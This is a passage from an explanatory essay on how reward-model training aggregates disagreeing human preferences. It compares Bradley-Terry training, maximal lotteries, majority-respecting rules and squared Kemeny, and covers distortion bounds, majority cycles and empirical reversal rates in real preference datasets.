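(This β has nothing to do with the KL penalty in RLHF.) With β = 0, this is the original rule. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the response with the highest u. In the limit, the method becomes the minimax rule, which picks the candidate whose worst pairwise result is best and satisfies Condorcet consistency. For the 100-voter cycle, u is 0.45 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.40 for C:

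| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first places | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| β = 0 | 37.5% | 29.2% | 33.3% |
| β = 10 | 54.8% | 15.7% | 29.5% |
| β = 50 | 92.7% | 0.5% | 6.8% |
| Maximal lottery | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50.0% |

With β = 0, A and B each get 83% of their first-place shares. The maximal lottery gives B less than half of its first-place share and C two and a half times its first-place share.

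Every finite β violates PMC if responses are ranked by their probabilities. Kim and colleagues give an example in which 30% of voters rank 1 > 2 > 3, 10% rank 2 > 3 > 1, 30% rank 3 > 1 > 2, and 30% rank 3 > 2 > 1. The majority ranking is 3, 1, 2. Response 1 loses to 3 by 70 to 30, so its u is 0.3, while response 2 loses both its comparisons by 60 to 40, so its u is 0.4. Response 2 is therefore more likely than response 1 for every β, although 60% of voters prefer 1. The ratio of response 2's probability to response 1's increases with β.

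In the limit, both probabilities are zero. Kim and colleagues count this as satisfying PMC because their definition requires only that a response the majority ranks higher gets *at least* as much probability. Ge and colleagues' definition requires the output to reproduce the majority's ranking, so a tie between 1 and 2 doesn't satisfy it.

The experiments show the expected trade-off. With 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, raising β increased the win rate against a random film from 60% to 78%, while α fell from 0.49 to 0. RLHF and Nash learning both had win rates of about 77% to 78% and an α of 0. The evidence from language models is weaker. In one test, an 80% group wanted answers at one level of expertise and a 20% group wanted them at another. The rule with β = 0 had an α of only 0.14, against 0.13 for direct preference optimization, a common alternative to RLHF that doesn't train a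 separate reward model. In a similar test on friendly and unfriendly styles, α was 0.50 for the rule and 0.38 for direct preference optimization.

### What replaces PMC and margin priority

A maximal lottery doesn't provide a full ranking. When a PMC ranking exists, its top candidate gets all the probability and the others tie at zero, so the lottery satisfies PMC only in the weak sense that Kim and colleagues use.

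The probabilities are also a poor guide to the majorities. In the 100-voter cycle, ranking the options by probability puts C first, then A, then B. This reverses the 60% majority for B over C and keeps the 55% majority for C over A, whereas margin priority requires keeping the 60% majority and reversing the 55% one. If instead 55% preferred B to C and 60% preferred C to A, B would be twice as likely as A, even though 65% of voters prefer A to B.

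Greater support can even reduce a candidate's probability. In another profile with the same margins as the 100-voter cycle, ten voters rank C > B > A. If those ten move A above B, A's lead over B grows to 75 to 25, but A's probability falls from 1/3 to 1/4 because the lottery shifts probability to C. This violates monotonicity, which Kim and colleagues list among the properties that maximal lotteries fail to satisfy.

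Defenders can reply that the lottery's guarantee applies to the whole policy. No policy beats the maximal lottery on average, whereas a model that always answers A, the choice of ranked pairs, loses 55 to 45 to one that always answers C. This guarantee is a reasonable replacement for margin priority if the only goal is to generate answers. It doesn't help a developer who needs to know which of two mediocre responses is worse, for instance to filter a dataset. Scoring responses by how often they beat the lottery doesn't solve this problem. In the example with five people, the lottery always returns blue, and red and green each win 40% of comparisons with blue, so they get the same score even though everyone prefers red to green.

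### Random answers

People may object to a system that answers the same question differently by chance, especially if they rely on the answer. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* quotes earlier advocates of maximal lotteries, who thought nothing could be fairer but that the public would first have to be consulted and perhaps educated.

Language models already sample their answers, and without a KL penalty the lottery adds randomness only when there is no Condorcet winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect the lack of a winner to be common, since no single summary of the French Revolution, for example, is likely to beat every other possible summary. They point to the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. A maximal lottery chooses only from this set, so much of the variation may be between good summaries. *Approximately Dominating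 Sets in Elections* (2025) shows that for any fixed tolerance, mixing a limited number of candidates is enough to approximate a maximal lottery, however many candidates there are.

The objection is more serious when the answers in a cycle recommend different actions. In the 100-voter cycle, the model would give answer C half the time, although only 20 voters rank C first and 60 prefer B to C. Developers could show several answers instead, which Halpern and colleagues discuss as an option for systems meant to reflect several points of view.

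### Near-duplicate responses

Adding exact copies of a response doesn't change the total probability that a maximal lottery gives to that answer. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can change the lottery, however similar they are. The change is often harmless. For example, if 51% of voters prefer a reworded C to the original and the two do equally well against A and B, the new wording takes over C's probability, and A and B keep theirs.

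The result is more fragile when preferences are nearly tied. Suppose 50.1% of people prefer A to B, so A gets all the probability. If a slightly edited B beats both A and the original B by the same tiny majority, it gets all the probability instead. Any Condorcet-consistent rule would do the same, including ranked pairs. *Independence of Approximate Clones* finds that ranked pairs' protection against clones generally doesn't extend to approximate clones, although it often did in real election data. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) proposes lotteries that guard against the worst case over a set of possible preferences. Adding copies that are no better than the original doesn't change these lotteries, but adding a slightly better copy still can.

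The proportional rule is more vulnerable because even exact copies can change its result. In the example with five people, blue gets 60% and red 40%. If we add a copy of red and voters choose between the two reds at random, each red has a u of 0.4, so together they get 57% and blue falls to 43%. A developer would therefore have to group equivalent responses before applying the rule, and how they decide which responses are equivalent would partly determine each group's share.

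## Should a bare majority decide?

A developer can accept PO and still reject PMC. LCPO and linear ranked pairs satisfy both, whereas evenly spread comparisons restore only PO, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that PMC is desirable in that setting anyway. Critics of PMC object that a tiny change in the pool of annotators can reverse a whole ranking, and that a majority that barely cares can overrule a minority that cares a great deal. Neither objection applies to PO, because if everyone prefers a to b, then a deserves the higher reward regardless of group sizes or how strongly each person feels.

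### One voter can reverse a whole ranking

Suppose, as in the colour example, that a share p of voters rank blue, red, green, and the rest rank red, green, blue. PMC requires the ranking blue, red, green if p is just above one half, and red, green, blue if p is just below. The groups disagree on two pairs, and both pairs switch when p crosses one half. With longer rankings, hundreds of pairs could switch together.

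Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, argue that in many settings a ranking with 51% of the weight should have 51% of the influence, not all of it. They revive a rule that Kemeny proposed in 1959 alongside the one now named after him. Squared Kemeny counts the pairs on which a ranking differs from each voter's ranking, squares each count, and returns the ranking with the smallest total. In the colour example, the ranking blue, red, green differs from two voters' rankings on two pairs each, for a total of 2 × 4 = 8. The ranking red, blue, green differs from all five voters' rankings on one pair each, for a total of 5, so squared Kemeny returns it.

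Squaring turns the rule into a kind of average. If two groups disagree on d pairs, a ranking that agrees with the smaller group on j of them has a score of p · j² + (1 − p) · (d − j)², where p is the larger group's share. The rule minimizes this score, which is lowest at j = (1 − p) · d, rounded to a whole number. Without the squares, the score is linear in j, so the ranking follows the larger group on every pair. Lederer and colleagues illustrate this with six hotels whose order by price and order by review score differ on ten pairs. If price has 70% of the weight, squared Kemeny follows the price order on seven of those pairs.

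The table shows what happens to the colours as the blue group grows.

| Share who rank blue, red, green | Any rule that satisfies PMC | Squared Kemeny | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Red, green, blue | Red, green, blue | Red, green, blue |
| 25% to 33% | Red, green, blue | Red, blue, green | Red, green, blue |
| 33% to 50% | Red, green, blue | Red, blue, green | Red, blue, green |
| 50% to 67% | Blue, red, green | Red, blue, green | Red, blue, green |
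| 67% to 75% | Blue, red, green | Red, blue, green | Blue, red, green |
| Above 75% | Blue, red, green | Blue, red, green | Blue, red, green |

BT training with an unrestricted reward follows the Borda column, so it also moves from one ranking to the other in steps here.

With only two responses, all of these rules switch at one half. Kim and colleagues raise this discontinuity as a problem for both RLHF and Nash learning, since without a KL penalty both go from never giving a response to always giving it. With the penalty, ordinary BT training shifts more gradually. At β = 0.1, a 51% majority multiplies the odds of its response by about 1.5. Training on majority votes is still abrupt, because every label for the pair flips at once when the majority changes.

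The jump looks worst when the voters are principles rather than people. If a developer gives helpfulness 51% of the weight and harmlessness 49%, PMC requires the reward to ignore harmlessness wherever the two conflict, which can't be what the developer meant by those weights. The case is less clear when the voters are people. Lederer and colleagues accept majority rule for elections and for finding a hidden truth, but not for a hiring committee whose ranking should reflect the range of views in a department. They also show that the two positions are formally close. The classic characterization of the Kemeny rule combines two standard conditions with a majority condition. Only squared Kemeny remains if the majority condition is replaced by a requirement that two groups split their disputed pairs in proportion to their sizes, and the rule must also be continuous.

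Squared Kemeny is not a ready replacement for RLHF, though. It respects unanimous preferences when every ranking is available, but not when the reward is linear. In the example with twenty candidates and six voters, a feasible ranking that reverses the unanimous pair disagrees with each voter on four pairs, so its squared distances sum to 6 × 4² = 96. For any feasible ranking that keeps the pair in order, the sum is at least 180. The rule also needs complete rankings, because it gives different outputs for the two earlier profiles that had the same pairwise results but different first-place shares.

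### Comparisons hide how much people care

Suppose the three people who prefer blue to red value blue at 0.2 and red at 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two value red at 1 and blue at 0. Red's total is 2.3 and blue's is 0.6. If instead all five value their favourite at 1 and the other colour at 0, blue leads by 3 to 2. If people always choose what they prefer, both populations produce the same comparisons, so no rule that uses only comparisons can pick the colour with the higher total in both.

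Real choices are less reliable than that, which helps. Someone who barely cares may choose almost at random, and someone who cares a lot will rarely slip. Researchers capture this with a separate BT model for each person, in which person i prefers a to b with probability

σ(k · (u_i(a) − u_i(b))).

Here u_i(a) is the person's utility for a, between 0 and 1, and k sets how reliably people follow their preferences. With k = 10, a person chooses the option they prefer 73% of the time when the utility gap is 0.1, and more than 99.99% of the time when the gap is 1.

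Win rates then reflect intensity, but σ distorts it by flattening out. The gap of 1 is ten times the gap of 0.1, yet it moves the probability only about twice as far from one half. Halpern and colleagues explain that for any such curve that is not a straight line, two populations can have the same win rates but different average utilities, even with just two responses and unlimited data. Other goals are no easier to reach. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), pooled anonymous comparisons can determine the order of responses only for goals that are affine in individual rewards, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. That excludes goals that give extra weight to the worst-off people.

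### How much welfare a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a rule can lose. A rule's distortion is the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the rule achieves, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 5 means that people may get a fifth of the average utility that was possible.

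Some distortion is unavoidable if each person judges one pair. With k = 10, suppose 4.8% of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority reliably picks a, which offsets the much larger majority's slight preference for the other responses, so every response wins half of its comparisons with every other. No rule can identify a from these comparisons, although its average utility is 0.048 and that of each other response is 0.0095.

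In general, for a large number of responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this. Gölz and colleagues prove that BT training with an unrestricted reward and no KL penalty has a distortion of at most D². They also prove that its distortion exceeds D once there are three responses, and that for large k it is at least about k, twice the optimum.

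| k | D, the best possible guarantee | D², the upper bound for BT training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof for maximal lotteries is short. As a person's utility gap grows from 0 to 1, the probability of choosing the better response rises at a rate of k/4 at first, but only at σ(k) − 1/2 on average. Averaging over people gives, for any two responses a and x,

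w(a over x) − 1/2 ≤ (k/4) · U(a) − (σ(k) − 1/2) · U(x),

where U is average utility and w is the share of comparisons that a wins. If x is the best response and a wins at least half of its comparisons with x, the left side is not negative. Rearranging gives U(x)/U(a) ≤ D. A maximal lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with any response, so the bound covers it.

The same argument covers a Condorcet winner, which beats the best response unless it is the best response. Copeland has a weaker bound of D², the same as BT training, because a Copeland winner that doesn't beat the best response still beats some other response that does. So if the goal is high average utility and a Condorcet winner exists, choosing it gives as strong a guarantee as any rule can, while choosing the Borda winner may not. This supports Condorcet consistency more than PMC, because distortion depends only on what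 the model generates, not on how the reward orders the other responses. The argument also assumes that the model can set its probabilities for each prompt separately.

The guarantees weaken as choices become more reliable. If people never make mistakes, every Condorcet-consistent rule has infinite distortion, and so does Borda. For example, the compromise candidate M wins under both Borda and majority rule, yet each voter might value their favourite at 1 and M at 0, which would make M worthless to everyone. With k = 5, the same voters' choices would reveal M's low value. P1 would beat M about 66% of the time, because P1's one supporter would almost always choose P1, while those who value both at 0 would choose at random.

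A KL constraint can make BT training much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses in which almost all comparisons involve c, but the reference model almost never gives c. For instance, with k = 10, nearly everyone might value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while one person in 5,000 values only b. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b loses slightly less often because of the few people who value it, so it gets a higher reward than a. The constraint prevents the model from switching to c, so it gives b, whose average utility is about a five-hundredth of a's. In a direct vote, a would beat b with about 73%. In the general construction, the loss grows exponentially with k, while the distortion of Nash learning stays at or below D.

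Oko, Ulichney and colleagues return to this mismatch between the comparison data and the model's own outputs in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards and judge it less harshly, calling it "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their subtitle. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.

Measured losses can also be far smaller than the worst case. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and generated one perfectly reliable comparison per person, a setting in which the theory gives no guarantee. For each of six overlapping groups, they divided the utility of the group's best fixed policy by the utility of the policy being tested. For the worst-served group, this ratio was 1.28 under Nash learning, 1.12 when the coffees were served at random, and 1.08 when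 the policy could depend on a person's groups. Compared with random serving, Nash learning raised average utility over the whole population but lowered it for several groups, as critics of majority rule would predict.

### The case for counting heads

Defenders of majority rule can reply that these totals depend on a common unit that nobody has measured. The usual argument for adding up utilities is John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. As Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, it shows that a collective preference must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if it meets standard conditions of rationality and is indifferent whenever everyone is. But the theorem does not supply the weights. A utility of 1 on one person's scale may equal 0.01 on another's, and someone has to decide how to convert between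 them.

In the BT model for individuals, choices depend only on the utility gap multiplied by k, which reflects how carefully an annotator answers. A careful annotator with a weak preference can therefore behave just like a careless one with a strong preference. The model separates the two by assuming that everyone has the same k. But in the example with the 4.8% minority, the majority may care a great deal and be tired. A total based on win rates would then give some people less weight because they did the task badly. Majority rule also lets careless answers dilute a group's vote, but it is not presented as a measure of how much people care.

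Equal votes also limit what people can gain by exaggerating. If developers asked for ratings and added them up, the three people who like blue slightly could report that they love it. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that recording only the direction of each preference removes this incentive. They show that when utilities are linear in the features, a separate vote on each question gives nobody a reason to lie.

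Averaging whole rankings brings exaggeration back. Take an example of Lederer and colleagues, here with ten voters:

- three rank a, b, c, d, e
- three rank b, c, a, d, e
- one ranks b, c, d, e, a
- three rank e, d, c, b, a

Kemeny returns the majority ranking b, c, a, d, e, and squared Kemeny returns b, c, d, e, a. Under squared Kemeny, the three voters who rank b, c, a, d, e can do better by claiming to rank a, b, c, d, e. The result moves to b, c, d, a, e, which differs from their true ranking on one pair instead of two. Under Kemeny, the same lie would leave them worse off, because the result already matches their true ranking. Kemeny rules out this kind of lie, in which the result moves to a ranking between the old one and the liar's own, but it is not immune to every lie.

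The strongest argument for majority rule may be that intensity of preference often makes no difference. If both sides care equally on average, the majority's choice also has the higher total utility. The objection from intensity matters only when the minority's stronger preferences outweigh its smaller numbers. A 49% minority has to care only slightly more than the majority, while a 10% minority has to care more than nine times as much.

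### What a large margin measures

That calculation suggests a compromise close to margin priority, in which narrow majorities can lose and wide ones can't. But it treats the margin as a count of people, and a margin can be large for other reasons. In each of the three populations below, *a* wins 73% of comparisons, with k = 10.

| Population | Average utility of a minus that of b |
|---|---|
| Everyone prefers a, by 0.1 | 0.10 |
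| 73% prefer a by 1, and 27% prefer b by 1 | 0.46 |
| 79% prefer a by 0.25, and 21% prefer b by 1 | −0.01 |

In the top row, the margin understates agreement, since nobody prefers b. In the middle row, it accurately reflects how many people prefer each option. In the bottom row, almost four fifths of people prefer a, but b is very slightly better on average.

A wide margin can also arise just because the comparison was easy. Suppose two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake. Nearly every annotator will notice it and choose the clean version, although it hardly matters to them. Now suppose two medical answers differ in a dose, and only the few annotators with training see that one is dangerous. The rest split evenly, so the safer answer wins narrowly. If a linear reward can't satisfy both preferences, margin priority keeps the one about spelling. Nehring and Pivato's defence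 of larger majorities assumed that all pairs matter equally, which is clearly false here. BT training has the same problem, since it too uses only the votes and the features.

A large margin is good evidence that a preference is widespread, weaker evidence that it is strong, and no evidence that it is important. This justifies favoring a 90% majority over a 55% majority when the two conflict and nothing else is known about the pairs, but it is a poor basis for choosing between majorities of 61% and 60%.

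### Feedback that would reveal intensity

Developers need more than one comparison per person to distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Suppose annotators judged the same pair twice and answered afresh each time. In the population where everyone prefers a by 0.1, 39% would contradict themselves. Where the minority cares more, 11% would, and where both sides care strongly, almost nobody would. In practice people remember their answers, so researchers use different questions and rely on assumptions about how preferences are structured. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions of this kind, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, and that asking for the best of three responses has a similar effect. Developers could then maximize any measure of welfare they chose.

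However, the extra data help only if the rule can use them to overrule a majority. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound D still holds with two or more comparisons per person for any rule that picks a Condorcet loser (a response that loses to every other in a majority vote) with a probability of at most one divided by the number of responses. Borda and maximal lotteries both meet that condition. To do better, a rule must sometimes favour a Condorcet loser because the people who want it care so much.

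Response times may be cheaper to collect. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of choice in psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until the total reaches a threshold for one of them. The larger the utility gap, the faster evidence builds and the sooner the person answers. The choices alone follow the BT model exactly. With k = 10, someone with a gap of 0.1 takes on average 4.6 times as long as someone with a gap of 1.

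Echenique and colleagues multiply each choice by a weight that depends on its response time. If everyone has the same threshold, the average of these weighted choices is an unbiased estimate of the average utility gap. This holds for any distribution of preferences, even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. The threshold need not be known in advance, because it can be inferred from the fastest responses. On simulated data and on data from an experiment in which people chose between sooner and later rewards, the method did about as well as one given the threshold, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased regardless of sample size.

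This is harder to apply to RLHF because standard preference datasets don't record response times, and an annotator who compares two long answers spends most of the time reading. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for such delays and for thresholds that differ between people, but a cautious person with strong preferences could still look like a quick one with weak preferences. Annotators who learned that fast answers count for more could also exaggerate their preferences by answering faster.

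Even a small study of this kind would narrow the dispute. Developers could collect repeated comparisons or response times on a sample of contested prompts and check whether the losing side tends to care more. If it doesn't, the objection from intensity matters little in practice and PMC reduces welfare only slightly. If it does, developers will have to decide whether people who care more should get more say, which they can't settle by collecting more feedback.

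## How often do the criteria conflict in practice?

The counterexamples to BT training use a few candidates at exact positions and voters divided in exact proportions, which real features and annotators may rarely match. In the most direct test, BT training reversed about 2% of unanimous preferences and 23% of other majority preferences, but the researchers scored the reward on the same comparisons they had fitted it to. Majority cycles occur in real data but force few reversals. Most preference datasets have too few labels per pair to show whether a preference is unanimous or how large a majority is.

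### Reversals in the Habermas Machine data

Nasipuri and colleagues used data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which a language model wrote statements to help groups find common ground. For each of 2,710 questions, five people ranked four statements. In each trial, the researchers drew 500 questions, which gave them 2,000 candidates, and used a small language model to represent each candidate as 768 numbers. They then fitted one linear reward to all 500 questions, either by BT training or with LP2 or LP3, the linear programs that allow each candidate a small correction. They scored only the linear part of the result, without the corrections.

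| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT training | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| LP2 | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| LP3 | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The last column implies that about a quarter of the preferences were unanimous, or roughly 750 per trial. BT training reversed about 17 of these and LP3 about 3. So PO fails with real preferences, but BT training was only a tenth as likely to reverse a unanimous preference as a split one.

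Most of these reversals were avoidable with the same features, since LP3 found a linear reward that reversed less than 2% of either kind. A linear reward that respects every unanimous preference almost certainly existed too, because there were 768 features and only about 750 unanimous preferences, so only specially aligned features would rule it out. LCPO would have found such a reward, but with 2,000 candidates it could need about two million linear programs.

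The experiment may make BT training look worse than it is, because the researchers kept every parameter between −1 and 1 and stopped the optimizer after at most 100 steps, so it may not have reached the minimum of the loss. BT training also fits vote shares rather than matching majority decisions, and a 3–2 split is close to a tie, so reversing one adds little to the loss. The paper doesn't report 3–2 and 4–1 majorities separately, so it doesn't show whether the methods reversed mainly narrow majorities, as margin priority would require.

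### No test on unseen comparisons

All the reported rates, including those in the paper's appendix, were measured on the same comparisons used to fit the methods, which makes low rates easy to achieve. The four statements for each question have three independent reward gaps, so 256 questions have 768. A linear reward with 768 features can therefore match any cycle-free preferences on 256 questions, even if the features are random numbers. 500 questions have 1,500 gaps, about two for each feature.

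The appendix suggests that much of LP3's success comes from this flexibility. The researchers used principal component analysis to reduce the number of features and repeated the test with 100 and 500 questions. These are LP3's total reversal rates:

| Features per question | 100 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 20.6% |
| 1 | 14.5% | 13.3% |

The rate depends mostly on the ratio of features to questions. It is 14.5% with 100 features and 100 questions, but rises to 23.5% with 150 features and 500 questions, despite the extra features. If LP3's reward captured a general pattern in what people like, adding questions shouldn't have raised the rate this much.

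The comparison between methods also changes when there are fewer features. On 500 questions, BT training reversed fewer unanimous preferences than LP3 at every reduced size. The rates were 8.3% for BT and 9.3% for LP3 with 150 features, and 3.3% and 5.1% with 500. A 5–0 vote affects the BT loss more than a 3–2 vote does, whereas LP3 weights them equally. A developer who prioritizes unanimity would have done better with BT training here, despite its higher total.

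*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested existing image preference models on unseen comparisons. Panels of five professional designers ranked four AI-generated designs per prompt, and the researchers checked whether the models agreed with the panel's majority. The best existing model, HPSv2.1, had been trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, and it agreed with the majority on 54.3% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A small model that the researchers trained on the designers' own rankings reached 61.1%. On an average pair, 74% of the panel sided with the majority.

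These are mostly prediction errors. HPSv2.1 had learned other people's taste in photo-style pictures, and no voting rule would have corrected that. But the user still gets the response that most people like less, just as when a voting rule fails. If reward models for text err roughly as often on new responses, the choice between LCPO, ranked pairs and BT training affects only a small share of all errors.

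### When disagreement grows

Nasipuri and colleagues also simulated voters to control how much they disagreed. They used a linear reward to produce a reference ranking of 50 candidates with 25 features, then gave each of 11 voters a noisy copy of it. The copies ranged from identical at the lowest noise setting to random at the highest.

LP3 reversed the fewest preferences of both kinds across the range. BT training reversed substantially more, and the difference grew with the noise. The paper presents these results as curves averaged over 20 trials.

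The curve for unanimous preferences is not very informative at the noisy end. If rankings are random, 11 voters agree on a given pair with a probability of 1 in 1,024. Fifty candidates form 1,225 pairs, so there are about 1.2 unanimous preferences per trial, or about 24 across all 20 trials. Most of these agreements are also coincidences, so a good reward need not match them.

Random noise is also a mild form of disagreement. In Ge and colleagues' six-candidate example, BT training fails because two groups hold systematically different views and the one preference they share barely affects the loss. Voters who each deviate at random from the same ranking don't form such groups. The synthetic results therefore show how the methods handle noise, but not what happens when people hold opposing values.

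### How common majority cycles are

Cycles matter because they are the one case in which no reward can respect every majority, however expressive the model. Liu and colleagues prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses n grows. The probability of at least one is no lower than

1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The theorem assumes at least three labelers who each have a strict ranking of all n responses and draw it independently from the same distribution. In the simpler version, every ranking is equally likely. In the more general one, each response has a weight, and a labeler builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly picking one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive numbers.

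The theorem keeps the number of labelers fixed, although Dong and colleagues cite it as being about a growing pool of labelers. Adding labelers can instead eliminate cycles, because if n is fixed and the weights all differ, the majority on each pair eventually favors the response with the larger weight.

The result is easy to see when all rankings are equally likely and the responses are divided into separate groups of three. With three labelers, each group independently has a 1/18 chance of forming a cycle. Thirty responses make ten groups, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 44%. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7%. But still only 1 in 18 triples forms a cycle, so most majorities remain compatible even when a cycle somewhere is nearly certain. Liu and colleagues also sampled the shares of voters holding each of the six rankings of three responses, and found a cycle in about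 6% of cases.

They prove a similar result for Condorcet winners, which matters more for maximal lotteries. As the number of responses n grows, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n with three labelers and 1/n^(2/3) with five. With three labelers, a hundred times as many responses makes a winner about a tenth as likely.

The bounded weights are the most doubtful assumption. If the largest weight is nine times the smallest, a labeler prefers the best response to the worst at most 90% of the time, no matter how many responses there are. But real responses include some that nobody would choose. The assumption is more plausible when the responses all come from one good model, because they tend to be closer in quality. Liu and colleagues themselves note that labelers usually rank only a few responses.

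Cycles are rare in political elections, although Liu and colleagues cite a documented case in a large electorate. Elections usually have few candidates and many voters, the reverse of the theorem's setting. Voters also often share a left–right ordering of the candidates, which makes cycles less likely.

Panels of annotators fall in between. Zhu and colleagues measured how often the majority preferences of five people over four items contain a cycle. They drew the panels at random from larger datasets, except where the panelists were their own designers.

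| Items | Panels with a cycle |
|---|---|
| AI-generated photo-style images, four best generators | 6.0% |
| Types of sushi | 10.7% |
| AI-generated graphic designs, by criterion | 6% to 15% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| Random rankings | 21.1% |

The film figure may be too high, because people rated the films from 1 to 5, so many of their rankings must have depended on how the researchers broke ties.

With four items and no tied pairs, reversing one of the six majority preferences is always enough to remove every cycle. Averaged over the nine design criteria, 11.7% of prompts had a cycle, so a ranking had to reverse about 1.9% of all majority preferences because of cycles. BT training on the Habermas Machine data reversed more than ten times that share of the split preferences, even after the researchers had deleted enough preferences to break every cycle. Cycles are therefore a minor source of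 reversals in panels like these. They may be more common when the judges are AI models. *Close and Sort* (2026) reports cycles in 1,249 of 3,600 profiles (35%) from language-model judges in a setting matched for ability.

Designers produced fewer cycles than random rankings would, from which Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers' disagreements are noise around a weak shared order rather than a clash between factions. But a low number of cycles doesn't rule out factions. Two factions with opposite rankings never produce a cycle, because the majority ranking is that of the larger faction. A dataset without cycles can therefore still contain a deep division, and the choice between majority rule and a compromise matters most in that situation.

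### Information loss and incompatible preferences

Dong and colleagues approach the question through the loss. They compare a reward model's average BT loss, L(r), with the lowest loss that any prediction of the vote shares could reach, L*. The difference splits exactly into two parts:

L(r) − L* = E[KL(p ‖ p_φ)] + E[KL(p_φ ‖ σ(Δr))].

Here p is the probability that annotators prefer one response to another, Δr is the reward gap, and E is the average over prompts and pairs. The model's reward depends on each response only through its features φ, and p_φ is the average of p over all pairs with the same features. KL measures how far the second probability is from the first. The split is exact because pairs with the same features have the same reward gap, so the fit to them depends only on their average p.

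The first term is the information the features lose, and the second is the disagreement the reward does not fit. More detailed features divide the pairs into smaller groups, which moves p_φ closer to p but can expose conflicts that averaging had hidden.

In the earlier three-response cycle example, the best reward has a loss of 0.057 per comparison with either one or two binary features. With one feature, p_φ is one half for every pair, so the whole loss comes from the first term. With two features, it all comes from the second term.

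The researchers ran experiments on jokes (the Jester dataset), sushi and chatbot answers (MT-Bench), using pretrained text encoders for the features. On all three, the first term fell and the second rose as they added dimensions, so the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They found the same pattern for direct preference optimization.

These findings don't justify keeping features coarse. If the new features include the old ones, a reward model can reproduce its old rewards without using the new ones, so the lowest achievable total can't rise. When the measured total does rise, training has failed to find the best reward. Richer features also never increase the average squared difference between p and p_φ. For cycles, the proof gives only a lower bound on their frequency that never falls as features get richer, which doesn't establish that conflict increases steadily.

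The second term can also be positive when there is no majority cycle. Suppose 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer a to c. The majorities agree on the ranking a, b, c, and a reward can produce it. But matching the first two shares requires reward gaps of 0.41 each, which put a 0.81 above c, while matching the third requires a gap of only 0.41. No reward can match all three shares, so the second term is positive even though PO, PMC and margin priority can all hold. The results on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers show that BT rewards fit vote shares imperfectly, but not how many majorities those rewards reverse.

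### Too few labels per pair

Counting reversals requires knowing what people prefer, which most training data can't establish. Zhu and colleagues note that the training set for HPSv2 has one annotator per pair. GenAI-Bench, another image dataset, has three per item.

Suppose 70% of people prefer a to b and the other 30% prefer b. Three randomly chosen annotators all prefer a with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and all prefer b with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. The annotators are therefore unanimous 37% of the time, despite the disagreement in the population, and about one in fourteen of those unanimous votes favors b, the option most people like less.

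| Share of people who prefer a | All three choose a | All three choose b | At least two choose b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 16.6% | 9.1% | 42.5% |
| 70% | 34.3% | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 0.1% | 2.8% |

A 5–0 vote can still go against what most people in the wider population prefer. If every level of support is equally likely in advance, the chance of this is 1 in 64, which would be about 12 of the roughly 750 unanimous preferences in each Habermas Machine trial. BT training reversed about 17 of those preferences. There is no evidence that these were the same pairs, but some of the reversals that count as failures of PO could match what most people want. To be 95% confident that more than 99% of people share a preference, a developer would need 299 annotators who all agree.

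Majorities are just as fragile. In *TASTE*, the designers were unanimous on 17.3% of their pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. A 3–2 majority would reverse if one designer changed sides, so PMC would require the reward to follow preferences that a slightly different panel might not share. Margins are cruder still, since with three annotators they can take only two values, 1/3 and 1.

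When each pair of responses has only one label, every recorded preference is unanimous, so the criteria no longer differ. LCPO then has to respect every label, and it returns nothing if no linear reward satisfies them all. Linear ranked pairs still returns a ranking, but its tie-break decides which labels it rejects. A dataset with only two responses per prompt can't reveal a cycle, because a cycle needs at least three.

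In some datasets, thousands of people judge the same items. In one, about 5,000 people ranked the same ten types of sushi, which is enough people to tell a 60% majority from a 65% one. But sushi rankings can't show how often a reward model's scores contradict such majorities when the items are new answers from a language model.
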